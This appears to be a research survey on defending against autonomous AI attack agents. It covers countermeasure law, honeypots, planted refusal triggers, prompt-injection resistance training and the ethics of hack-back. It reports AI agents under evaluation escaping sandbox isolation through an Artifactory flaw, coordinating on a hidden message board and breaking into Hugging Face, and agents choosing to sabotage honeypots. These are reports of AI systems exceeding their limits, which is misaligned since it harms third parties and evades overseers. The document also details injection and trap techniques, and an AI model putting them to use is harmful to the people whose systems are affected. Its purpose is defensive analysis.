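The articles define when a state may take a countermeasure, an act that would normally breach its obligations to another state but is lawful because the other state broke the law first. Its purpose must be to get that state to meet its obligations, and punishment is not a valid purpose. A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force or violate fundamental human rights. The main conditions are these:

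| Condition | Requirement | Difficulty with an autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prior wrong | The other state must be responsible for a breach of international law that injured the state responding | A state is not automatically responsible for criminals or runaway agents on its territory |
| Notice | The injured state must call on the other to stop, then normally announce its decision and offer to negotiate; it may take urgent steps to protect its rights | The operator may move the agent after a warning |
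| Proportionality | The response must be in proportion to the injury, given the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved | The defender may not know what else runs on the server |
| Reversibility | As far as possible, the response must allow both states to return to normal legal relations | A blocked connection is easy to restore, but erased data may not be |

Governments disagree about whether a state must give notice before responding to a cyber intrusion. In 2018 the UK's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that notice should not always be required when the intrusion is covert, because a warning could reveal sensitive capabilities. The exception for urgent steps partly supports him, but a government that always claimed urgency would make the notice requirement nearly meaningless.

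Attribution is a greater problem. Under the commission's commentary, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if it blames the wrong state, its response is itself unlawful. Identifying the model and harness would rarely show which state was responsible. Investigators would need evidence that a state carried out the attack or directed those who did.

Private companies cannot take countermeasures of their own. If a government instructs a company to attack a foreign server, the government is responsible for what the company does. If the United States issued letters of marque, it would therefore be responsible for at least some of its private operators' mistakes.

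When no state is behind an attack, as with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, there may be no prior wrong to respond to. A government could instead plead necessity, which does not require one. It would have to show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Japanese officials have cited necessity as a possible basis for disabling foreign servers. Necessity might justify acting against an attack that was about to shut down a power grid, but probably not against the theft of a company's customer records.

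### Ruses and perfidy

In armed conflict, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war. Its examples include camouflage, decoys and misinformation. A honeypot full of false military plans would normally be a ruse, as would a dummy radar that attracts an armed drone.

Perfidy, the unlawful kind of deception, means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection, or requires them to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy, because the enemy held fire to obey the law.

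A military unit might disguise its server as a hospital's so that an enemy agent trusts a file there and copies it to the enemy's machines. The disguise relies on the protection that hospitals have, but the Protocol's ban on perfidy would not apply if the file only copied or deleted data, because nobody would have been killed, injured or captured. The ban might apply if the file made a vehicle crash and kill its crew.

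It is also unsettled whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Perfidy involves betraying an enemy's confidence, and an autonomous drone that classifies an object as an ambulance has no confidence in the ordinary sense. One answer is that the people who programmed the drone to spare ambulances relied on the signal being genuine. If armies could freely exploit such programming, their enemies would have a reason to remove it, and real ambulances would lose their protection. Misusing the red cross emblem is a separate violation, whether or not anyone is hurt.

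### Text that harms whoever steals it

The hardest case for domestic law is a trap that stays on the defender's server unless an intruder copies it. Suppose a company puts a text-only document in a private database. An intruder's agent copies the document, treats the text as an instruction and deletes its operator's files. The company has not connected to the operator's machine or written a program that runs there.

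The company could argue that it may keep any text it likes on its own server and that it didn't invite anyone to take it. Text cannot delete a file by itself. The attacker built an agent that acts on what it reads, gave it the ability to delete files and sent it to steal the document. The attacker could also have prevented the harm by running the agent in a sandbox. On this view, the company is no more responsible for the harm than someone whose stolen recipe makes the thief ill.

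The comparison fails if the owner poisoned the recipe on purpose. A prosecutor would point out that the company wrote the text to damage a computer it did not own. The US statute covers "information" as well as code, so it may not help the company that the text is not a program. The company could reply that the thief took the document and that the company transmitted nothing, but a server does send a file when a visitor requests it. The British offence of impairing a computer does not depend on transmission, so the company would have fewer arguments there.

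The older law on traps also counts against the company. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser wounded by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. The court held that the owners could not use a device likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property. Deleted files are far less serious than a gunshot wound, so the case does not settle the matter, but it shows that people who set traps for trespassers on their own property can still be liable for some of the harm they cause.

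Tracking devices raise a milder version of the problem. A company can plant a document that reports its location when someone opens it, or a false password that triggers an alert when someone uses it. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) treats both as "passive" hack-back. The password is easier to justify because the alert comes from the company's own system, while the document has to make someone else's computer send a message. Graves's bills would have explicitly allowed such documents if they started on the defender's computer, did no damage and created no back door. That he proposed this suggests defenders could not be sure the documents were already legal.

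No court appears to have ruled on planted text that harms an intruder's AI agent. One of the closest decisions, *Clements-Jeffrey v. City of Springfield* (2011), concerns a stolen laptop bought by an Ohio teacher, who said she hadn't realised it was stolen. The owner had paid a company that recovers stolen computers, and the company used software on the laptop to intercept the teacher's private messages and explicit images. The federal court let her lawsuit go ahead. It distinguished between making a stolen computer report its location and intercepting its user's communications.

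If courts took the same approach to AI agents, the effect the defender intended would probably matter more than where the text was stored. Text that makes a model refuse to continue would be fairly easy to justify, because it stops the agent without harming the operator's files. A prosecutor could still call the stoppage an impairment, but would have to explain why an intruder is entitled to a working attack tool. Text written to make the agent erase its operator's disk would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary destructive command.

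## Whether these measures survive attackers that adapt

In most tests so far, the attacking agent had no warning of the traps it would meet. Real attackers who know about a defence can filter it out, teach their agents to recognise it, switch to a model it does not affect, or train a model to resist it. They can also run the attack again and hope for a better result.

Published refusal triggers are the easiest to defeat because a harness can delete known text before the model reads it. The defender can write a new trigger, but Tracebit had trouble finding ones that worked, so replacing a trigger takes much more effort than blocking one.

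A filter that looks for any suspicious text covers more kinds of planted orders, but it also hinders the attacker's own agent more. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such filters in *PIPETTE* on agents doing everyday tasks. PromptGuard, which discards a whole document if part of it looks suspicious, cut successful injections against a small Qwen model from 33% to 10%. But the agent completed only 26% of its tasks under attack, down from 44% with no filter. An attacker's agent would lose information in the same way. If the filter discarded a file because it held a planted order, the agent would also miss any real password in that file.

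Filters are little use against false information, so the agent has to work out that the system itself is fake.

### Recognising a honeypot

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, measured how much telling an agent the known signs of honeypots helps it recognize them. Their agent, also called Rouxii, faced three widely used honeypots that imitate an SSH server, an industrial controller and a fuel-tank monitor. One version of Rouxii saw only its raw scan results. The other also saw known signs of these honeypots marked in the results, with a rule for interpreting them. Both versions used the same tools and the same three downloadable models. The researchers ran them on 11 network layouts, some with a real SSH server, and repeated the full set 12 times.

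The agents identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19%) without the clues and 979 (97%) with them. They also mistook the real SSH server for a honeypot less often with the clues (one of 142 verdicts) than without them (seven of 142), so the clues didn't just make the agents suspicious of everything.

The two versions had received almost the same evidence. The difference was largest for the industrial honeypots, where the rate rose from 11% to 97%. Cordeiro and colleagues think the models had too little information about industrial protocols to interpret the evidence. An attacker can fix that with a page of instructions, without a better model.

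The 97% applies to honeypots whose telltale signs were already in the agent's prompt. A decoy that a company built for itself would have no published description. But many defenders use the standard programs and do not keep them up to date. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet scan that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had gone 31 months without an update.

Some signs that a machine is a honeypot are difficult to remove, even when the honeypot is well maintained. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes botnets that test a compromised machine by trying to attack others from it. A responsible defender has to block those attacks, which reveals the honeypot. A language model can fake a reply showing that an outside connection succeeded, but an attacker who owns the server at the other end will see that nothing arrived.

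Attackers often recognize a decoy too late to avoid detection. Rouxii had to connect to a service and try some logins before it could judge whether the service was real. In a company's internal network, where nobody has a reason to touch the decoy, those logins would already have raised an alert. Recognition therefore weakens traps meant to delay or mislead an attacker more than those that only raise an alarm. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) presents an agent that tries to recognize decoys earlier. It screens machines before connecting, ranks them according to a limited budget, and leaves early if a machine looks fake.

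An attacker can also attack the honeypot itself. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws in the honeypots' code and gave Rouxii tools to exploit them. One tool froze the industrial honeypot while its ports still appeared open, and left no entry in its log. Another changed the data that the fuel-tank honeypot showed to later visitors. When the version with the clues had to decide whether to sabotage a honeypot it had found, it chose to do so in 655 of 663 cases. The researchers reported the flaws to the maintainers. A honeypot that records no attacks may have been disabled, so defenders should check that it is still running.

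### Recognising a trap and acting on it anyway

An agent that recognises a trap may still walk into it. Prinos, Brush and Denton, of the security company Horizon3.ai, studied this in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) using Honeyquest, a questionnaire that researchers had earlier tried on people. It describes a network that mixes genuine items with bait, and scores which ones the participant chooses to attack. They collected 10,962 decisions from 21 models and compared them with those of 47 human testers. The people took the bait about 37% of the time, according to hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026).

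Prinos and colleagues concluded that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than it works on people. They also found that agents kept acting on false evidence after identifying the trap. This is compatible with the 97% figure from the Rouxii tests, which measured whether an agent could label a honeypot correctly, not what it did afterward.

A questionnaire is weak evidence of behaviour in an attack, because the agent cannot test a suspicious item and loses nothing by choosing it. But Roh and colleagues saw something similar when ARTEX attacked working applications. In ten runs, ARTEX reported that some item was a decoy or trap. In five of those, it still presented another planted secret as genuine. In one, it identified an administrator password as fake because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as real. The researchers had told ARTEX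 to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them. They examined only the final reports, so they do not know which item ARTEX came across first.

Rouxii's answers are harder to interpret. After a warning that honeypots were present, the version with the clues still recommended attacking 21% of the systems it had labelled as honeypots, compared with 27% for the version without the clues. Some of these recommendations may have been deliberate, since Rouxii had tools for sabotaging honeypots.

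The same warning also made the agents more cautious. With the clues, they dropped 40% of the targets they had planned to attack, compared with 23% without, and the planned targets included real services as well as honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect in people. The 130 professional testers made less progress when they knew there might be decoys, even if they could not tell which systems were fake. Tracebit's fake test report exploited the same caution. An attacker who teaches an agent to avoid decoys may also make it easier to scare away from real targets.

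### Training agents to resist injection

AI companies are training their models to ignore planted instructions, mainly to protect customers. A developer usually has one model write injections, keeps those that work, and trains the agent to continue its task despite them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 with an attack model called GPT-Red, according to *PISmith* (2026). By OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on the company's hardest test of direct injection.

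He and colleagues found that training an agent on a larger collection of successful attacks does not always make it safer. They compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33%. Yet under the worst of three new attacks, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was compromised on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers suspect that both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished.

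The PIPETTE system rewards the attack model for finding new kinds of injection. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and the system breaks the descriptions down into a set of basic strategies. The attack model gets a higher reward if the existing strategies do not explain its latest success.

PIPETTE then trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's goal. The training also scores each token the agent writes by comparing how likely the token would be if the user had told the agent to ignore the planted text with how likely it would be if the user had told the agent to obey it. Tokens that are more likely in the first case raise the score. Scoring each token gives a more precise signal than a single score for the whole task, which can teach the agent to quit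 whenever something looks suspicious.

On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, the success rate of fixed injections fell from 33% to 0.5% for one small model and from 13% to 0.4% for another. The researchers also used a search program that kept rewriting the injection, making up to 248 attempts on each of 40 tasks.

| Model | Tasks hijacked before training | Tasks hijacked after training | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
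|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40% and 41% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70% | 5% | 94% and 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10% | 51% and 49% |

These tasks were hard to protect. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, notes that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected model. But the injections came from a small model with four billion parameters that had no instructions for beating PIPETTE in particular, so a stronger model might do better.

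A defender who plants text in a honeypot is in a worse position than that search program. The defender must write the text in advance, often without knowing the attacker's model, and may get only one chance before the agent moves on. The results for fixed injections, which are below 1%, are therefore the closer comparison.

### Safer for users, harder for defenders

Training a model to keep to its operator's task helps an AI office assistant resist instructions in a stranger's email, and it also helps an attacking agent resist instructions planted in a honeypot's files. Pasquini and colleagues designed Shibboleth to work without prompt injection partly because models and harnesses increasingly resist it.

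Developers could not easily make an exception for defenders. A model would have to recognise orders from legitimate defenders, and criminals could copy any phrase it accepted as proof into an email to somebody's assistant. The exception would also let anyone disrupt an authorised security test. Hijacked assistants put ordinary customers at risk, so developers have good reason to accept that attackers benefit too.

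Attackers can also do this training themselves. Anyone can download all four models that He and colleagues trained, so a criminal group with enough skill and computing power could harden its own copy.

Cruder training can have a side effect that helps defenders. With one standard method that He and colleagues tested, Llama's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40% to 15%. One likely reason is that the agent had learned to give up when it read anything phrased as an order. This would frustrate ordinary customers, but it would help a defender if an attacker's agent did it. Better methods such as PIPETTE remove this advantage.

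Training an agent to resist orders in what it reads does not make it doubt false information. PIPETTE's second check lets the agent use what it reads as information, as long as this does not give it a new goal. Trying a planted password or running the rigged programs that BlackSea leaves as bait would pass the check, because both serve the attacker's goal. A provider's filter for forbidden subjects also works separately from this training. Of the measures in the earlier sections, direct orders are therefore the most likely to stop working, and convincing false information should last longer.

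### Repeated attempts

A measure that stops most attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With Tracebit's refusal triggers in place, agents gained administrator access in 5% of runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With all nine of Tracebit's later traps, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is 87%.

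| Success rate per run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 11.6% | 71% | 92% | over 99% |
| 18.6% (13 in 70) | 87% | 98% | over 99% |

Retrying is cheap. At Astra's average of $21.77 a run, 20 runs against all nine traps would cost about $435.

Real runs are rarely independent, because the same cause can make many of them fail. If the fake test report always works on a model, that model's twentieth run will fail like its first. Each of the seven models had ten runs, and only three models produced the 13 successes in 70 runs: Astra had eight, Opus three and GLM two. Suppose an attacker picks one of the seven at random and uses it for all ten runs. If each model's observed rate is its true rate, the chance of at least one success is about 41%, less than half the 87% calculated from the pooled rate.

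Switching models removes much of that protection. An attacker who ran each of the seven models once would have an 89% chance of getting past the traps at least once. An attacker who knew that Astra did best would need two runs for a 96% chance. These figures assume that no provider blocks the attack, since Tracebit left blocked runs out of its results.

A defence with a 5% failure rate can be good enough if someone acts on its alerts between runs, but poor if nobody does. If the first attempt sets off a canary and the defender revokes the stolen access, there may be no second attempt. If nobody responds, the attacker can carry a list of false leads into the next run, which gives it an advantage.

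### What zero successes can show

ARTEX had compromised 30 applications without the shadow-copy router, and it failed on every one with the router in place. That doesn't show that the router is an exception to this arithmetic, because a defence that sometimes fails can still hold 30 times in a row.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is the rate at which 30 clean runs would happen only 2.5% of the time:

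(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 11.6%

The result is strong evidence that the router helps, but it does not show that the failure rate is close to zero. If the true rate were at the upper limit of 11.6%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 71% of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1%, Roh and colleagues would have needed about 370 runs without a failure.

Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX only once on each application with the static router, so they did not measure how much the result varies between attempts on the same application. The router might protect most applications every time and fail repeatedly on a few where the planning agent had missed the flaw. Neither attacker in their tests had a method for detecting deception or could change how the router identified it. The 11.6% limit accounts for chance only under those conditions, and more runs of the same kind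 would not show how well the router works against an attacker who changes them.

### Stronger models and curiosity

Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. Astra's results support this, since it succeeded in eight of ten runs while four of the other models had no successes in ten runs each. The 95% interval for the success rate is 44% to 97% for Astra and zero to 31% for a model with no successes, so chance is unlikely to explain Astra's lead over those four. Opus's three successes in ten runs are less convincing, since a gap between three and zero could easily be luck.

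It is less clear that general ability explains the difference. The four models that failed completely with the added traps had almost always reached an objective without them. Also without the traps, Astra averaged 2.4 objectives per run, slightly below the average of 2.48 for all seven models. Skill at breaking in therefore did not predict resistance to deception in this test. Persistence may have mattered more, since some agents believed the fake report and gave up while Astra kept working.

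Other experiments also gave mixed results. Roh and colleagues' planted secrets sometimes fooled ARTEX, running on a smaller DeepSeek model, but never Opus 4.8. However, BlackSea's bait worked in nearly every run of leading 2026 models, and the Rouxii tests show that modest models can become very good at spotting honeypots when told what to look for. Knowing about a particular trap may matter as much as general ability.

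Tracebit expects that even as models get stronger, it will be very hard to train one that is an excellent attacker and never falls for deception. It argues that curiosity is part of what makes an attacker effective, because an agent in an unfamiliar network has to follow promising leads to find a way in, and some of those leads can be false. Tracebit sells deception products and admits that it is biased.

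The argument is partly right. An agent that ignored every doubtful lead would miss real weaknesses, as the agents that trusted the fake report did. But a good attacker can check a false lead, drop it and try another, though this takes time and money. The traps made Astra much slower and less productive, yet most of its runs still reached at least one objective. Defenders can keep using an attacker's curiosity to slow it down, but they cannot count on this to keep a capable attacker out.

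Tracebit also expects its research to enter models' training data soon. Future models may then have been trained on descriptions of these traps before they encounter one, which would make them much like the version of Rouxii that had the clues.

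## Harm to bystanders and the moral limits of a counter-attack

A defence that stops an attacker can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. The owner of a hijacked computer is the most exposed, because the attack appears to come from that computer. People who share a service with an attacker can lose it when a defender blocks the attacker. Authorised testers use the same software as criminals, so they look hostile to anyone who does not know about the test. Some victims have no connection to the attack, such as airline crews who receive false satellite positions and visa applicants delayed by the Welchia worm.

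A web decoy can easily catch harmless crawlers. If a search engine's crawler followed a link to a fake page, Roh and colleagues' router would treat it as an attacker, and the search engine could then show the fake site to the public. A company can list its decoy pages in robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers follow. Intruders often read that file for hints, so the list may also draw them to the decoys.

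### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent visitors if attackers are rare. Suppose a company handles a million sessions, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 hostile sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged sessions are hostile.

If *h* is the share of all sessions that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile sessions that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged sessions that are hostile is

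h·s / (h·s + (1 − h)·f)

The same problem affects medical screening for rare diseases. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, used a medical test with 99% accuracy to explain it to security researchers. Catching more attackers hardly helps. If the company's detector caught all 100, the hostile share would rise only to 9%. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

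| False-alarm rate | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flagged sessions that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 99% |

Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is this low takes a lot of testing. Roh and colleagues' router made no false alarms in 117 runs, but that result is statistically consistent with a rate of up to 3.1%, at which the router would flag about 31,000 of every million harmless sessions. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,700 runs without a false alarm.

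An 8% hit rate may be tolerable if the company only shows flagged visitors a decoy. About 1,000 people might see a slow or false page, but staff can restore their access when they complain. If the company instead erased the computer behind every flagged session, it would destroy about 11 computers belonging to harmless users for each computer used in an attack.

A decoy can also strengthen the evidence that a session is hostile. Suppose 90% of the flagged attackers try a planted password and only 1% of the flagged harmless visitors do. The company is left with 81 attackers and 10 harmless visitors, so 89% of the remaining sessions are hostile. This assumes that the detector and the decoy make unrelated mistakes, which may be wrong because an authorised tester would probably trigger both.

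Even if a session is certainly hostile, its address may belong to another victim's computer. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far the visible source of an attack can be from the people responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents could still get software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks, and broke in.

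The agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating.

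For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible:

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | Security tools produced warnings, but their priority was too low and nobody connected them in time | Did not know about the attack |
| 13 | Cut off the agents' network access | Did not know about the attack |
| 16 | Disclosed the attack, said it had told law enforcement, and did not know which model was behind it | Learned of the attack from the disclosure |
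| 17 | Heard from OpenAI | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 | Was still investigating | Detected agents attacking its own systems but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found | Realised that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | Could now name the source | Announced its agents' role |

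The companies made the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that the company had already done so because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and a storage account that OpenAI was investigating. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name or whether it understood what it meant.

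### Whom a counter-attack would have reached

If Hugging Face had struck back on 12 July at the machine the agents were working from, it would have hit a container, an isolated computing environment, rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The customer had left an application in it open to the internet, and the agents had taken it over. Even Hugging Face's published account needed a correction on 29 July to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal itself, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

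The kind of planted code that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues demonstrated would probably have run first in the container of a Modal customer who had made a security mistake but had not attacked anyone.

Erasing the container would also have destroyed evidence. According to Hugging Face's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered some of the agents' logs from the container and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face calls its response a "counter-intervention", but the summary has no details on how it got the logs or whether the customer agreed. Copying logs does far less harm than erasing a machine, but it would still be an intrusion without the owner's permission.

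The rest of the agents' equipment also belonged to other people. They stored stolen data and attack files in somebody's account on another service, using a password that had leaked earlier, and used login tokens that Hugging Face's users had exposed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agents sent commands through text-sharing sites and more than 100 disposable addresses on a service that records web requests. Blocking those services entirely would have cut off their ordinary users.

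Hugging Face could close one part of the command channel without affecting anyone else, because the agents had left commands in a public dataset on its own platform. A program on the compromised machines checked that dataset every five seconds.

If a counter-attack had reached OpenAI, it would have entered a research network that also ran other work. The agents used their message board to share files and tools, so a rigged file might have spread to agents in tests unrelated to Hugging Face.

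Cutting off the agents' access ended the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a counter-attack was not needed to stop it. The agents were still free to attack others, which supporters of hacking back could cite as a reason for a counter-attack. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI broke further into OpenAI's own network. But OpenAI began shutting down the tests soon after it investigated the alert that day, and it had good reason to cooperate once it knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face. An earlier message to OpenAI would probably have achieved more than a counter-attack, though Hugging Face would first have had to work out whom to contact.

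The harm was also smaller than it must have seemed at the time. The agents reached several internal systems and stole credentials, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern security tests. An engineer at Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it requested only a simulation of that command. Hugging Face could not have relied on that during the attack, so it would be unfair to judge its response by what it learned afterwards. Still, a defender who is uncertain how much harm an attack will do has a reason to prefer responses that can be reversed.

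### The defender's own agents

Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to analyse it. At first, the same kind of guardrail that Tracebit uses against attackers blocked the analysis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis involved sending large numbers of real attack commands to commercial models, and the providers' filters rejected the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

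A planted refusal trigger could cause the same problem. If an attacking agent reads the trigger and prints it, the text may end up in the company's logs. A model that the company uses to investigate the attack could then read the logs and stop too. Even if the trigger had already halted the intruder, the company would take longer to find out what the intruder had done.

A company can choose triggers that don't affect its own models, though it would have to check them again if it changed its AI provider. It can also follow Tracebit's suggestion to put triggers where only a broad search would find them. An agent repairing one program should need only that program's password, while an intruder is likely to read every password it can. This placement is sensible, but the company's own security agents also search widely and could find the triggers too.

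Tracebit also considered the staff who might come across such disturbing text. Encoding it in base64, a common way to write data as letters and numbers, makes it unreadable at a glance. In early tests, models that could easily decode the text still set off the trigger about 90% of the time.

Planted orders could be more dangerous than refusal triggers, because the company's own agent might obey them. AI Now Institute's *Friendly Fire* describes an attack that turns agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against their users during defensive work. A defender's own trap could accidentally have a similar effect. For example, a security agent that followed Mantis's planted text might search endless folders while the intruder carried on.

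### The No-IP seizure

Users of a shared service can suffer even when a court approves the response. In 2014 Microsoft was fighting two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, whose operators often used No-IP, a service that gives a computer a fixed name on the internet even when its address changes. Customers used No-IP for purposes such as reaching home servers and security cameras, while criminals used it to communicate with infected machines.

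Microsoft sued Vitalwerks, the company that runs No-IP, and the two people suspected of writing the malware. A federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of more than 20 No-IP domains without hearing from Vitalwerks first. Microsoft planned to send traffic for about 18,000 suspect names to a sinkhole and let all other traffic through.

The filter failed when the seizure took effect on 30 June. Vitalwerks said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the volume of requests and that about 1.8 million customers were affected. Microsoft acknowledged that a technical error had cut off some legitimate users, and returned the domains within days. In a settlement announced on 9 July, it accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the malware's operators and said it regretted the inconvenience to customers.

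The seizure disrupted attackers, and the security company Kaspersky estimated that it affected at least a quarter of the targeted-attack groups it was tracking. But Vitalwerks said it would have blocked the suspect names itself if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft had reason to doubt No-IP's existing controls, but it could have requested the blocks before taking over names used by so many other people. Microsoft's list of suspect names also failed to protect other customers, because the servers that had to apply it were overloaded.

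### Self-defence and its critics

The main moral argument for hacking back is self-defence. A person attacked in the street may use force when no police officer is near, and police rarely arrive in time to stop an intruder who can rob a cloud account in minutes. Supporters add that a victim may fend off an attacker without knowing who they are. In *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin examined six common arguments about the practice and found the case against it less decisive than many critics assumed.

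However, breaking into an attacker's computer may not stop a theft in the way that fending off a blow stops the blow. If the data has already been taken, entering the computer is more like searching a suspect's home than defending oneself, and the attacker may have copied the data elsewhere. The argument from self-defence is therefore strongest during an attack and weaker once it is over.

Another objection is that the defender may not know enough to justify a counter-attack. In *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* (2004), the philosopher Kenneth Himma argued that people may act on a moral principle such as self-defence only if they have adequate reason to believe that its conditions are met. Victims of an intrusion rarely know enough about the machines between them and the attacker to predict the effects of their response. Hugging Face's situation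 on 12 July fits this description well.

The owner of a hijacked machine is a hard case for theories of self-defence. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that people may kill someone who blamelessly threatens their lives, such as a person the wind blows onto them, but may not kill a bystander to save themselves. Michael Otsuka replied in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994) that such a person is no more liable to attack than a bystander. The machine threatens the defender but its owner does not, so the owner looks like a bystander on both views. The owner may have been careless, as Modal's customer was, but leaving an application open hardly seems to justify destroying everything in it.

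Most intrusions do not put a life at stake, so the ban on harming bystanders is not absolute. In Joel Feinberg's well-known example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts permissibly but still owes the owner compensation. A defender who damages a bystander's computer in an emergency would also owe compensation, and would have to find out whose computer it was before paying.

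These arguments lead to four tests. A response is *necessary* if no less harmful one would work, and *proportionate* if its expected harm is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. It must *discriminate* between attackers and bystanders. Whoever carries it out must take *responsibility for errors* by looking for them, undoing the damage where possible and compensating the people affected. The tests overlap with the law on hacking back and on countermeasures between states, but they apply even where the law is unclear or does not cover a case.

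### Three responses compared

A canary passes the tests easily. It changes nothing outside the defender's network, and if an employee opens it by mistake, the alert usually just takes up an analyst's time. It becomes riskier if the alert triggers an automatic punishment. For example, suspending a doctor's account because she opened the wrong file could harm a patient. A company that automates the punishment should have someone who can check the alert and restore the account quickly.

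A refusal trigger also does little harm to most people who encounter it. When nobody can respond to an alert in time, it is easier to justify than a canary alone. But it can stop harmless agents as well as hostile ones, so whether it spares bystanders depends on where the defender puts it and which models it affects. An authorised tester might lose an afternoon's work, but an agent that stops halfway through a change to a hospital's or factory's systems could leave them in a dangerous state, whether or not the agent was hostile. A company should keep a record of its triggers, test them on its own agents and be able to remove them quickly.

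Counter-attack code that runs on a relay machine (a computer through which an attacker passes traffic) usually fails at least two of the tests. The defender may be unable to tell whether the attacker owns the machine, and may never learn what the code damaged. The code may also be unnecessary, since the defender can cut its own connections and ask the hosting company to stop the machine. The defender cannot judge proportionality without knowing what else the machine does, since it might control a building's heating or hold somebody's only copy of their work.

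Code that reports the machine's address and then deletes itself is easier to defend than code that wipes the disk. Wiping the disk might be justified in an emergency, such as when an attack is about to cut power to a hospital and the hosting company does not answer. But the company would usually do better to disconnect the hospital's controls, which it has permission to do, than to send code to a machine it knows nothing about.

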